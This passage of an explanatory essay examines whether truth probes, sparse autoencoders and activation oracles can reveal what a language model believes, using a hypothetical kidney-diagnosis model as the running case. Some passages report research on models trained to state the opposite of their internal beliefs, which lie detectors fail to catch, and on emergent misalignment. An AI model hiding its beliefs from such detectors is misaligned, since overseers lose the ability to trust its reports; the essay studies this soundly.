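Here *h* is the recorded activity, *m* is its average over all the statements, *w* is the list of weights, called the *truth direction*, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers then test the probe on new statements, topics and sentence forms. A common score is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher reading than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always ranks the false statement higher scores 0. Researchers can also add the truth direction to the model's activity while it reads a false statement. If the model then calls the statement true, it probably uses this direction when it answers.

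Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a probe learns to predict its labels, which match the truth only if the labeller made no mistakes. If the clinicians labelled the 1,000 patients above, a probe that tracked their verdicts would score 100% and one that tracked whether patients had the disease would score 98%, so the developer would keep the wrong probe.

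Perfect labels don't solve the problem either. On a list of well-known facts, truth coincides with scientific acceptance and with properties such as "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X". Levinstein and Herrmann think better lists could exclude some of these properties but not all, because people struggle to label the claims that would separate the rest from truth.

### Probes without labels

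Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method uses pairs of texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If the model knows the answer, it should represent one text as true and the other as false. The probe gives each text a number between 0 and 1, *q*₊ for the "yes" version and *q*₋ for the "no" version, and training minimises

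penalty = [*q*₊ − (1 − *q*₋)]² + (the smaller of *q*₊ and *q*₋)².

The first part makes the two numbers add up to one, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The probe's accuracy was often above 80%, slightly higher than that of the models' own answers.

However, Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can also reach a penalty of zero. For example, a probe could output *q*₊ = 1 and *q*₋ = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for the rest. Both parts of the penalty would then be zero for every question, although the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is true.

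In practice, probes have also learned to detect features other than truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple statements and their negations in Meta's LLaMA 30b, the probes reached very low penalties but were only 50% to 57% accurate. The probes at two of the three layers had learned to detect which sentence contained "not". Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, and their probes often learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was positive.

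Another of their experiments is close to Candidate C. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of each review, which was randomly assigned. The probes tracked Alice's opinion, not the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's "positive" or "negative" matched the final word of the prompt.

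A further version avoids this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the test question. In the examples, Alice sorts texts by topic correctly, except that she always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes trained by Burns's method predicted Alice's answer, and the others predicted the correct one. They differed only in their random starting weights. The model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, apparently represented both the correct answer and what Alice would say, and chance decided which one a probe found. (Two simpler methods without labels mostly found the correct answer.)

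### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on labeled affirmative sentences, and these probes did worse than guessing on negated scientific facts. Adding the affirmative versions of the test sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in which a statement's truth shows up along two directions. True statements always lie on the same side along the general direction, but their side along the polarity direction depends on whether they are affirmative or contain "not". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't separate the two directions, so it learns a mixture.

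Suppose, for example, that the polarity part is twice as strong as the general part in an early layer and half as strong in a later one. In the early layer, the true statement "Paris is in France" then has general and polarity coordinates (1, 2), and "Paris is not in Spain", which is also true, has (1, −2). A probe trained on affirmative sentences learns the direction (1, 2), so it gives the second sentence a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3.

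| Statement | True? | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | −5 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | −3 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | No | 3 | −3 |

In the early layer the probe gets every negated sentence backwards, and in the later one it gets them all right.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities scored close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. The two-dimensional picture therefore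 seems to describe a stage in the model's processing.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had already dealt with negation by training on sentences together with their opposites. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified Spanish–English translations with over 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also checked that the probes weren't detecting how probable a text was. LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", though it would make the sentence false. Across negated sentences about cities, truth and probability correlated at −0.63.

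Marks and Tegmark's intervention is the best evidence that models use a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They took the average activity for true statements about cities, subtracted the average for false ones, and added the difference to LLaMA-2-13B's activity while it read false translations. This moved the model's answers 85% of the way to those it gave for true translations. Subtracting the difference while the model read true translations moved its answers 97% of the way to those it gave for false ones. But Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they say their results cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

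### Which models, layers and questions

Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the probes for failing on negation, but in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to the models. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the version of that model trained to follow instructions. Beating chance is a low standard, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The direction the probes find also comes from training, since probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights scored at most 0.58 on sentences about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

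Even a consistent truth direction depends on the type of question. Poulis and colleagues tested four models with between 2 and 9 billion weights. Truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts and in much later layers for arithmetic, and it was hard to read for arithmetic with three operations. A probe trained on two-city statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82.

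Instructions changed the direction too. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and compared the new direction with the old one by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles in early and middle layers. The instruction also improved probes trained on arithmetic with two operations, which had carried over poorly to simple facts but now scored 0.96 on them.

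Diagnosing chronic kidney disease requires combining a patient's age with several test results and their dates, which is more like counting the cities on a list than recalling where Paris is. A probe built from facts about cities could therefore fail on patients' records even if the model diagnosed every patient correctly. The developer would have to build the probe from similar records, with the same instructions, and compare its results across many layers.

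Training documents can also change which claims a model represents as true along a truth direction. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained four copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, each on invented documents that gave a different account of why most people use AI chatbots: to help others, to exploit others, to get ahead legitimately, or just to finish a task. The researchers used statements about cities and translations to find a truth direction in the original model. Each copy represented its own documents' account as more true along that direction than the other three.

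At most one of the four accounts can be right about most users, so the direction gave a high reading to a false account in at least three of the copies. It was tracking either what each copy had come to believe or what its documents said. This is the same distinction as before, between *p* and "the documents say that *p*", and the result fits both.

Probes also do badly when a model hides what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of the beliefs shown in their written reasoning. The detectors based on internal activity were much less accurate on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

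### Models that play Darwin

To separate truth from what somebody believes, researchers need claims on which the two differ, and the history of science contains many. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used such claims to ask whether a model that plays Charles Darwin starts to represent Darwin's mistakes as true.

They studied 15 characters. Ten were historical figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each character, a language model wrote 120 *era-believed* statements, which are false but which the character would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. It also wrote 120 *era-false* statements on similar topics, which are false and which the character would have rejected. Other sets covered truths that people of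 the era accepted, truths they rejected, and facts about the modern world.

The researchers put Llama 3.3 70B into character in four ways. They described the character in the instructions, supplied up to 32 biographical questions and answers without naming the person, trained the model on 300 answers in character, or put it through Open Character Training, a longer procedure that starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. For comparison, they trained a model on bad medical advice, which makes its character broadly malicious, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They repeated the main tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

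The model took on the roles readily. With a description in its instructions it answered every question about its identity in character, and after training on the 300 answers it did so 98% of the time. (The biographical facts worked only about half of the time.)

The researchers then scaled the truth probe's readings so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also had the model assert each false claim, challenged it, and gave it a task whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

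| Training | Rise in truth reading | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The 0.12 figure appears to be the change left after subtracting the change for era-false statements. The last row concerns different claims, and its rise of 0.28 is for those that deny or praise historical atrocities.

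Ordinary role-play changed what the model said far more than it changed the model's truth readings. After training on the 300 answers, claims believed in the era scored 0.43 on the scale, while truths accepted in the era scored 0.86. The model often withdrew a claim while staying in character. Open Character Training had a deeper effect, and made the model deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

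Role-play had a small selective effect. Raw truth readings fell for all kinds of statement once the model was in character, but less for era-believed statements than for era-false ones. The difference was positive for all 15 characters when the researchers used instructions or the 300 answers. On Llama, part of the difference had little to do with the character, since facts about other people produced a difference of 0.67 and Wikipedia passages on unrelated subjects produced 0.36, compared with 0.88 for biographical facts about the right person. On Qwen, only the right person's facts produced a positive difference.

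The result most relevant to Candidate C comes from a second probe, which the researchers trained to separate era-believed from era-false statements. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction. That is closer to zero than is typical for two random directions, which would differ from zero by about 0.023. The truth probe gave similar average readings for the two kinds of falsehood, −1.10 for era-believed and −0.97 for era-false, compared with +0.41 for truths that people of the era accepted.

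So Llama's truth direction does not simply track what the character it is playing would say or what educated people of some past era believed. This is evidence against a crude version of C, in which the model represents only what the author of a text would assert.

The study separates truth from what past experts believed, but it doesn't count against the version that matters in the kidney case, in which the probe tracks what today's experts accept. The instructions for writing era-believed statements required them to be false "by modern scientific/historical consensus", so today's experts reject every statement that counted as false. A probe that read "today's experts accept this" would have produced the same results.

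The second probe may have been detecting how claims sound rather than the era's opinion of them, since abandoned theories such as the aether sound different from claims that somebody made up or that the era had already debunked. The behavioural test has a similar flaw, because the challenge was "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and a model that withdrew the claim may have been deferring to experts. The probe and the behaviour agreed to some degree, which is some reassurance. The model defended about 7% of claims with low truth readings and 27% of those with high ones.

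### Claims that would separate the two contents

Better data would contain statements of all four kinds: true and accepted by experts, true and rejected, false and accepted, and false and rejected. If truth and acceptance go together in every example, adding more examples doesn't help separate them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an exact version of this problem for models that follow instructions about what to answer. A probe built only from cases where the model complies cannot distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, even when the truth can still be read from the model's activity.

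Some common ways of cleaning data remove examples that would help separate *p* from "experts say that *p*". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. The paper checks consistency by asking each question five times, then discards questions where the default belief differs from the accepted truth. This makes sense for testing whether detectors can recover knowledge that a model contradicts in role-play, but some of the discarded questions would be worth keeping for separating the two beliefs.

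We can identify few claims that today's experts get wrong, because once somebody demonstrates a mistake, experts usually change their minds and the textbooks follow. Models trained only on old text offer one way round this, because we can now label the mistakes experts made at the time. The best claims to test would be those that experts denied even though the old texts contained good evidence for them. Around 1900, for example, some prominent doctors blamed scurvy on tainted meat, although naval records had long shown that lemon juice prevented it. If a model trained on texts of that period said that lemon juice prevents scurvy, it would be doing more than repeating those doctors.

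The developer doesn't need labels for claims that divide experts. The developer can ask for the probability that a claim is true and, in a separate conversation, for the share of experts who would accept it. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 and a share of one half, it is not just reporting expert opinion. The dispute about older patients' kidneys would be a poor choice for this test because it is partly about the meaning of a word. A disagreement about whether a certain drug slows the disease would be better.

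The clearest examples are claims the model can check for itself. Suppose a textbook table gives the total of 17, 25 and 38 as 90, and hundreds of papers have copied the figure. The model can predict that the next paper will give 90 and can also work out that the total is 80. Its answer to "What is the total?" shows which figure it puts forward as true. Since truth probes work poorly on arithmetic with several steps, the model's answers are probably a better guide here than its internal activity.

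### The experts' verdict in the kidney case

To test Candidate C, the developer needs patients whom the clinicians would misdiagnose by their own standard. Suppose a search of the training text shows that the clinicians often diagnose the disease after any three low readings, without checking that the readings span three months. They state the three-month rule correctly in their articles and would admit the mistake if somebody pointed it out, so this is carelessness, not a third definition.

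The developer writes a record for a 70-year-old man. His filtration rate was 70 on 20 February, then 41 on 3 March, 8 April and 12 May, the date of the record, and he has no other sign of kidney damage. His rate has been low for at most 81 days, which the model can work out by counting, so he does not have *chronic* kidney disease by either the guideline's definition or the clinicians' own. The clinicians would still say that he does.

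The developer puts two questions to the model in separate conversations.

| What a plain diagnosis expresses | "Does he have chronic kidney disease?" | "Would these clinicians say that he does?" |
|---|---|---|
| The training community's concept (B) | No | Yes |
| The experts' verdict (C) | Yes | Yes |

The second question only checks whether the model has information about the clinicians' habit. If the model answers no to the first question and yes to the second for most of 20 such patients, C is a bad account of its diagnoses.

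If it answers yes to both, that does not yet establish C. The model may have counted wrongly, or it may have picked up the clinicians' habit and so believe that the man has the disease. To help distinguish these possibilities, the developer can warn the model that the clinicians who wrote its training text often forget the three-month rule. A model that believed the diagnosis on their authority then has a reason to check the dates and withdraw it, but one that was only reporting their verdict does not, because the warning makes it no less likely that they would say yes.

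Slocum and colleagues tried something similar with a probe. They warned a model that its training had included false facts, and this lowered the probe's truth readings more for claims stated in the model's instructions than for claims it had learned from documents. In the kidney case, the developer should also include a harmless warning in some conversations, such as that the clinicians often misspell drug names. If the model withdraws the diagnosis after that warning too, it is only reacting to criticism.

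A good result on these 20 patients supports the same reading of the original sentence about the 72-year-old woman, but doesn't prove it. The model might use its own judgment when it can count days, but rely on the clinicians' opinion when a case depends on how a scan looks. The developer should therefore also test other mistakes that the clinicians make, such as overlooking scars on scans, if the model can see the scan.

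The test also can't distinguish between the two thresholds. The 70-year-old man does not have the disease whether the threshold for older patients is 60 or 45, so a model that passes may have either the wider community's concept (A) or the training community's (B).

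## Looking inside the model for the concept

A truth probe may show that the kidney model represents its sentence about the 72-year-old as true, but not which definition of kidney disease the sentence involves. To find that out by looking inside the model, the developer would have to locate the state that represents the disease and then work out what that state represents.

Finding an internal state and working out what it stands for are separate tasks, but researchers often use "feature" for both the state and what it stands for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend distinguishing the *vehicle*, such as a neuron or a direction in the model's activity, from its content. A pin on a map is a vehicle whose content is the town it marks, and nobody can tell which town that is by examining the pin. Philosophers have proposed several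 accounts of what gives an internal state its content, but each faces difficulties when applied to language models.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

Suppose a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, we need to know what it would be for part of a network to represent a word as a verb. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this example to introduce three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent a property:

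- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Researchers can test for information with a probe and, as with beliefs, test for use by altering the model's internal activity. Harding connects the third condition with a system's failures. If researchers edited the activity so that "waltzes" counted as a noun, and the model then accepted the sentence, the result would support their explanation of its mistake.

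The third condition is disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps it. In one of its examples, a network almost matches a simple circuit that compares inputs, but treats two different inputs as the same. This misrepresentation may help explain the network's wrong answer. We can hardly do without the condition here, because whether the model has made a mistake about the 72-year-old depends on whether we attribute to it the wider community's concept (A) or the training community's (B).

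If the kidney model's activity records the patient's age and filtration rate, it carries information about both thresholds, and a probe could learn to read off either "below 60" or "below 45". The use condition can help choose between them, since the verdict may depend on only one. But the third condition reopens the question of which content to attribute, because Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task, including what counts as a good output. The state behind this verdict misrepresents the patient if the developer scores the answers against the KDIGO guideline, but represents her correctly if the developer scores them by the clinicians' ratings.

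### What training selected the state for

Information alone can't settle what even a simple state represents. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain state in an animal's brain, and horses sometimes cause it in poor light. The state might represent dogs and be wrong when a horse causes it, or it might represent "dogs, or horses in poor light" and never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlations between a network's activity and the world cannot solve it.

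On the *teleological* account, a state's content depends on its function, which is what evolution, learning or design selected it to do. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but they kept the habit because those things were usually food. A frog that catches a flying speck of soot has failed at its task. Training could give a network's states functions in a similar way. It adjusts weights to reduce error, whereas mutations are random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter because both processes supply a standard for when the system is working normally.

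Language models pose a problem because different stages of their training supply different standards of success. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has correctly predicted what people would write but has given a false answer to the question. Pretraining selects for correct prediction, since it changes the weights only according to how well the model predicted the next token. Human raters can reject an answer because it is false, so their feedback selects for true answers.

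In the kidney case, pretraining therefore favours the experts' verdict (C), while the raters' feedback favours B, or A if the raters were trying to apply the official definition but had the number wrong.

### Maps inside the network

According to the *structural* account, a set of internal states represents something by having a similar structure. Rats have brain cells that are each most active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. The cells form a kind of map, and in several theories of route planning, rats use this map to find the shortest way. Language models also contain such structures. When prompts mention historical events, the activity along certain directions tends to order the events by date.

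Resemblance is too common to be enough for representation. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that the system use the structure and that the structure's match with the world help explain why the system succeeds.

A further objection is that if a model has only handled text, its activity may match the world only because text does. A model that links Poland to Warsaw and France to Paris could be using a map of countries and their capitals, or a record of which names tend to appear together. Williams suggests testing countries where these differ, such as Australia, which texts probably mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust the activity to fit the capitals more closely, then adjust it to fit the word pattern instead, and see which change improves the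 model's performance more. He reports a partial version of this test, in which researchers pushed the activity for a city away from its true coordinates and the models got worse at naming the country, but the researchers did not try adjusting the activity to fit the word pattern.

For the kidney model, this account is better at distinguishing patients from what clinicians write about them than at distinguishing the two thresholds. A network might rank patients from the healthiest kidneys to the sickest, and the ranking would be the same whichever threshold defined the disease.

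### Black and white, or mine and yours

The Othello experiment shows how much a probe's result can depend on the categories that researchers choose. The first probes read each square as black, white or empty with very few errors. But if the network's activity stored only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could have learned the rules of Othello and calculated the board itself. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activity to change the state of a square. The network's predicted moves changed to match the edited board, and some of them were illegal on the real one.

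These probes could combine numbers in complicated ways. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that much simpler probes worked if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) cite this as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network.

To see why the labels matter, suppose one number in the activity is +1 when a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent.

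| Player to move | Colour of the square | Owner | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| Black | White | Yours | −1 |
| White | Black | Yours | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | +1 |

A simple probe with the labels "mine" and "yours" reads this number perfectly. The same probe learns nothing with the labels "black" and "white", because the number averages zero for both colours. A more flexible probe can still recover the colour by combining the number with whose turn it is.

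Similarly, the kidney model might record how far a rate is from a cutoff for the patient's age, rather than whether the rate is below 60. A woman of 72 with a rate of 52 would then be 7 above the cutoff for her age, and a woman of 50 with the same rate would be 8 below hers. A developer who trained a simple probe only on the guideline's labels might conclude that the model had no clear concept of the disease. If a simple direction fitted age-adapted labels much better, that would be some evidence for B.

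### Do deeper layers use alien concepts?

A failed probe can also make a network look stranger than it is. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million weights that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without searching possible continuations. They looked for six concepts that human players use, including the knight outpost (an advanced square from which enemy pawns cannot easily drive a knight away) and control of the centre.

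Lomasov and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on positions that experts had labelled, and applied them at four of the network's 18 layers. In the early layers, the best probes were correct up to about 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations" as the network gets closer to choosing a move.

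Lomasov and colleagues also collected 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings are no use. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. The best probe's accuracy fell from 84% to 72% for knight outposts, and from 77% to 73% for control of the centre. They describe the overall drop as 10% to 20% and attribute it to memorised patterns, but the falls in their detailed results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

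Weak probes could explain much of this. The probe that could use the activity at all 79 tokens did worst, scoring only 57% to 67% on ordinary chess, even though its input included the one token that the other two probes used. Its low scores must therefore reflect the way it learned or a shortage of examples. The shuffled positions are also hard for the network itself, which plays them at closer to an amateur level.

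The decline in the deeper layers has ordinary explanations too. After using a knight outpost to choose its move, a network may stop representing the outpost. The concept might also persist in a form these probes could not read, as colour does in the Othello table. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues more generally that we should allow for several vehicles and formats within one network.

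The study shows that these probes recover less in deeper layers, but it does not show that those layers use alien concepts. To show that, researchers would have to identify what the deeper layers represent and demonstrate that it explains the network's moves better than the human concepts do. Lomasov and colleagues did not alter the network's activity, so we don't know whether the network uses even the concepts their probes read well.

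High scores also need checking. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 proof that activity in larger models has more chances to match a property by accident. When the researchers corrected for this, many reported similarities between different models disappeared. One precaution is to train the same probe on shuffled labels and see how well it does.

### Features that nobody labelled in advance

A *sparse autoencoder* avoids choosing the categories beforehand. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

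*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ, with most of the *a*'s equal to zero.

Here *h* is the activity, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *a* is how strongly that direction is present. Researchers name each direction after looking at what makes it active. Goldstein and Levinstein report that this method found thousands of interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for particular people or places, for errors in code and for deceptive behaviour. Many responded to the same thing in different languages and in images, and researchers could strengthen them to steer the model.

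Researchers again rely on their own categories when they name the features. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) discuss a similar method for networks that recognise animals. Researchers generate the image that most strongly activates some part of the network, see a dog's snout in it, and conclude that this part is a snout detector. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels that the researchers have called a snout. Something about the network has to make it a snout *for the network*, and we can't learn what that is from the image.

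The number of features also depends on the researchers' setup, and a different setup may split one feature into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that there must be a single correct way to divide up a network, since biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them is the real mechanism. Suppose a coarse dictionary for the kidney model contains one feature for kidney disease, while a finer one has separate features for dialysis, diabetic damage and mild loss of filtration in old age. The last feature is active for the 72-year-old. The two groups of doctors disagree about whether to call that loss a kind of kidney disease, so the developer should check how the feature affects the verdict before naming it.

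### Putting internal states into words

A newer method uses another model to do the naming. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the *activation oracles* published by Karvonen and colleagues. These are language models trained to take a network's activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. These oracles have uncovered problems, such as misalignment, that further training had introduced into a model.

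An oracle would be convenient for the kidney developer, but its answers would need interpreting too. If it answers that the model "thinks the patient is free of chronic kidney disease", the developer still has to interpret "chronic kidney disease", now as used by a second model with its own training community. The developer would do better to ask a question that avoids the phrase, such as below what filtration rate the model's verdict would have changed, and then check the answer by changing the rate in the record.

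Such descriptions may also be inaccurate. Research on introspection, in which a model reports on its own states, gives a reason for caution. Researchers at Anthropic changed a Claude model's internal activity and asked the model what it noticed. According to Williams and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald showed in 2026 that these results establish only that the model can detect *some* interference, not that it has direct access to the content of the state the researchers put in. Anyone who relies on a model's reports to attribute content needs the model to have that access.

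An earlier experiment compared how well a model predicted its own behaviour with how well a second model, trained on the first one's outputs, predicted it. Oracles could be tested in a similar way. If a model that sees only the patient's record guesses the kidney model's threshold as accurately as an oracle that reads the kidney model's activity, the oracle may be relying more on its knowledge of doctors than on that activity.

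### Identical models with different contents

Externalism would limit even a perfect method for reading internal states. Imagine a second world in which the guideline committee adopted a threshold of 45 for people over 65. The clinicians who supply the training data there write the same texts and give the same ratings as ours, and the texts in both worlds don't mention the guideline. The two developers use the same procedure and get identical weights. Both models output that a 72-year-old with a rate of 52 does not have chronic kidney disease.

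Every probe, intervention and autoencoder would give the same result for both models. But if the wider community determines the content, the sentence is false in our world and true in the other. The models resemble Putnam's two cooks, whose minds are alike but whose word "aluminium" refers to different metals.

History can make the same kind of difference. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact duplicate of a person. Nothing has selected the states of this "Swampman" for anything, so on the teleological account they have no settled content at first. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts this, but thinks the states could acquire content as the duplicate learned from its surroundings. A network that got the kidney model's weights by accident would be a similar case, and examining the weights could not reveal the accident.

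Internal evidence can still show whether a model is set up to defer. Suppose the developer finds the internal state that records the official guideline's value and changes the recorded value from 60 to 45. If the model's verdicts on older patients change as a result, its use of the term follows the guideline. The developer then has to read the guideline to learn whether those verdicts are true.

### Which threshold drives the verdict

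Changing the filtration rate in a record is enough to reveal the kidney model's working threshold, but the model's behaviour shows less clearly how it reaches its answer. Two different processes could produce the same final sentence about the 72-year-old. The model might classify her as healthy from the start, or it might first classify her as having the disease, by a threshold of 60, and then suppress the diagnosis because raters disliked seeing it in older patients.

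To tell these apart, the developer needs to find the model's internal state for having the disease. A probe trained only on patients about whom all the doctors agree may learn to read the filtration rate instead. If some of these patients have a rate of 20 and the others have a rate of 95, the probe may put its boundary halfway between, at 57.5. It would then classify a patient with a rate of 52 as having the disease, but only because of the examples the developer chose.

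A better training set contains only patients with the same filtration rate. Suppose all of them are over 65 with a rate of 90, and half have a sign of lasting kidney damage, such as albumin in the urine or scarring on a scan. Both definitions count that half as having the disease, and the probe can't use filtration rate to tell the two halves apart. The developer then checks that the probe also picks out patients with a rate of 20 and no such sign. If it doesn't, it may have learned only to detect albumin and scarring. Altering the state the probe detects should also change the model's diagnosis.

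The developer can now apply the probe to the 72-year-old, layer by layer.

| Middle layers | Last layers | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No disease | No disease | The model classifies her by a threshold of 45 |
| Disease | No disease | The model classifies her by a threshold of 60, and a later step changes the answer |

To confirm the second result, the developer would look for the later step and switch it off. If the model then outputs that she has the disease, its original sentence probably did not express its classification of her. That would count against B, even if B had predicted the model's answers well.

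The first result would rule out this kind of suppression, but the model could still have the wider community's concept and a false belief about the threshold. The correction test remains the better way to check for that.

### How much the evidence is worth

Goldstein and Levinstein are optimistic about this kind of research. They admit that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but point out that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". They expect that, as researchers learn what internal states do, it will become clearer whether models have beliefs, at least on theories that identify beliefs with internal representations.

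Friedman and Duede think this puts things in the wrong order. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Research on electric fish is a more detailed example. Scientists had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body. They realised that prey produce much more localised signals only after watching the fish catch prey, and they then found a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed.

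Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, or treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the length of a trial. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief should change only with the evidence. The kidney model might treat the 72-year-old as healthy when writing her a reassuring letter but not when choosing the dose of a drug that the kidneys remove. The developer can discover this only by giving the model both tasks. Friedman and Duede would also vary the model's instructions, the prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They do not reject internal research, but they deny that it provides most of the answer.

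Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. They use the snout detector to argue against sufficiency. To argue against necessity, they imagine a speaker who normally produces sentences by quick shortcuts. A module in her brain contains the rules of grammar, but it only occasionally checks and corrects the shortcuts. Someone who recorded her brain while she talked would find the shortcuts and miss the rules, although the rules determine whether her sentences are grammatical. The module could even be outside her head, as a linguist or a whole community that corrects her.

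The argument against necessity seems right, and it applies to the kidney model. If the model uses a shortcut that works for most patients, the standard for whether it is right may come from whoever corrects it, and we can't tell who that is by examining the shortcut. During training, the raters corrected the model using a threshold of 45. If doctors who follow the guideline began correcting it instead, the standard could change before anything inside the model did.

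The argument against sufficiency is weaker when researchers do more than name pictures. If altering a supposed snout detector makes a network misclassify dogs as cats, and only when the snout is visible, that is some evidence for the label. The label might still be inexact, since the state could represent anything shaped like a snout, not just snouts. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that such findings, combined with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about content.

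Williams and colleagues argue against choosing between behaviour and mechanism, since researchers need behaviour to know what a mechanism has to explain. The kidney test, for example, looks for thresholds of 45 and 60 because doctors use them and because the model's answers changed at one of them. A developer who had started with the weights would have had no reason to look at a 72-year-old with a filtration rate of 52. But if the model classifies her as ill and then suppresses the diagnosis, the developer could ask it the same question repeatedly and still mistake its answer for its opinion.
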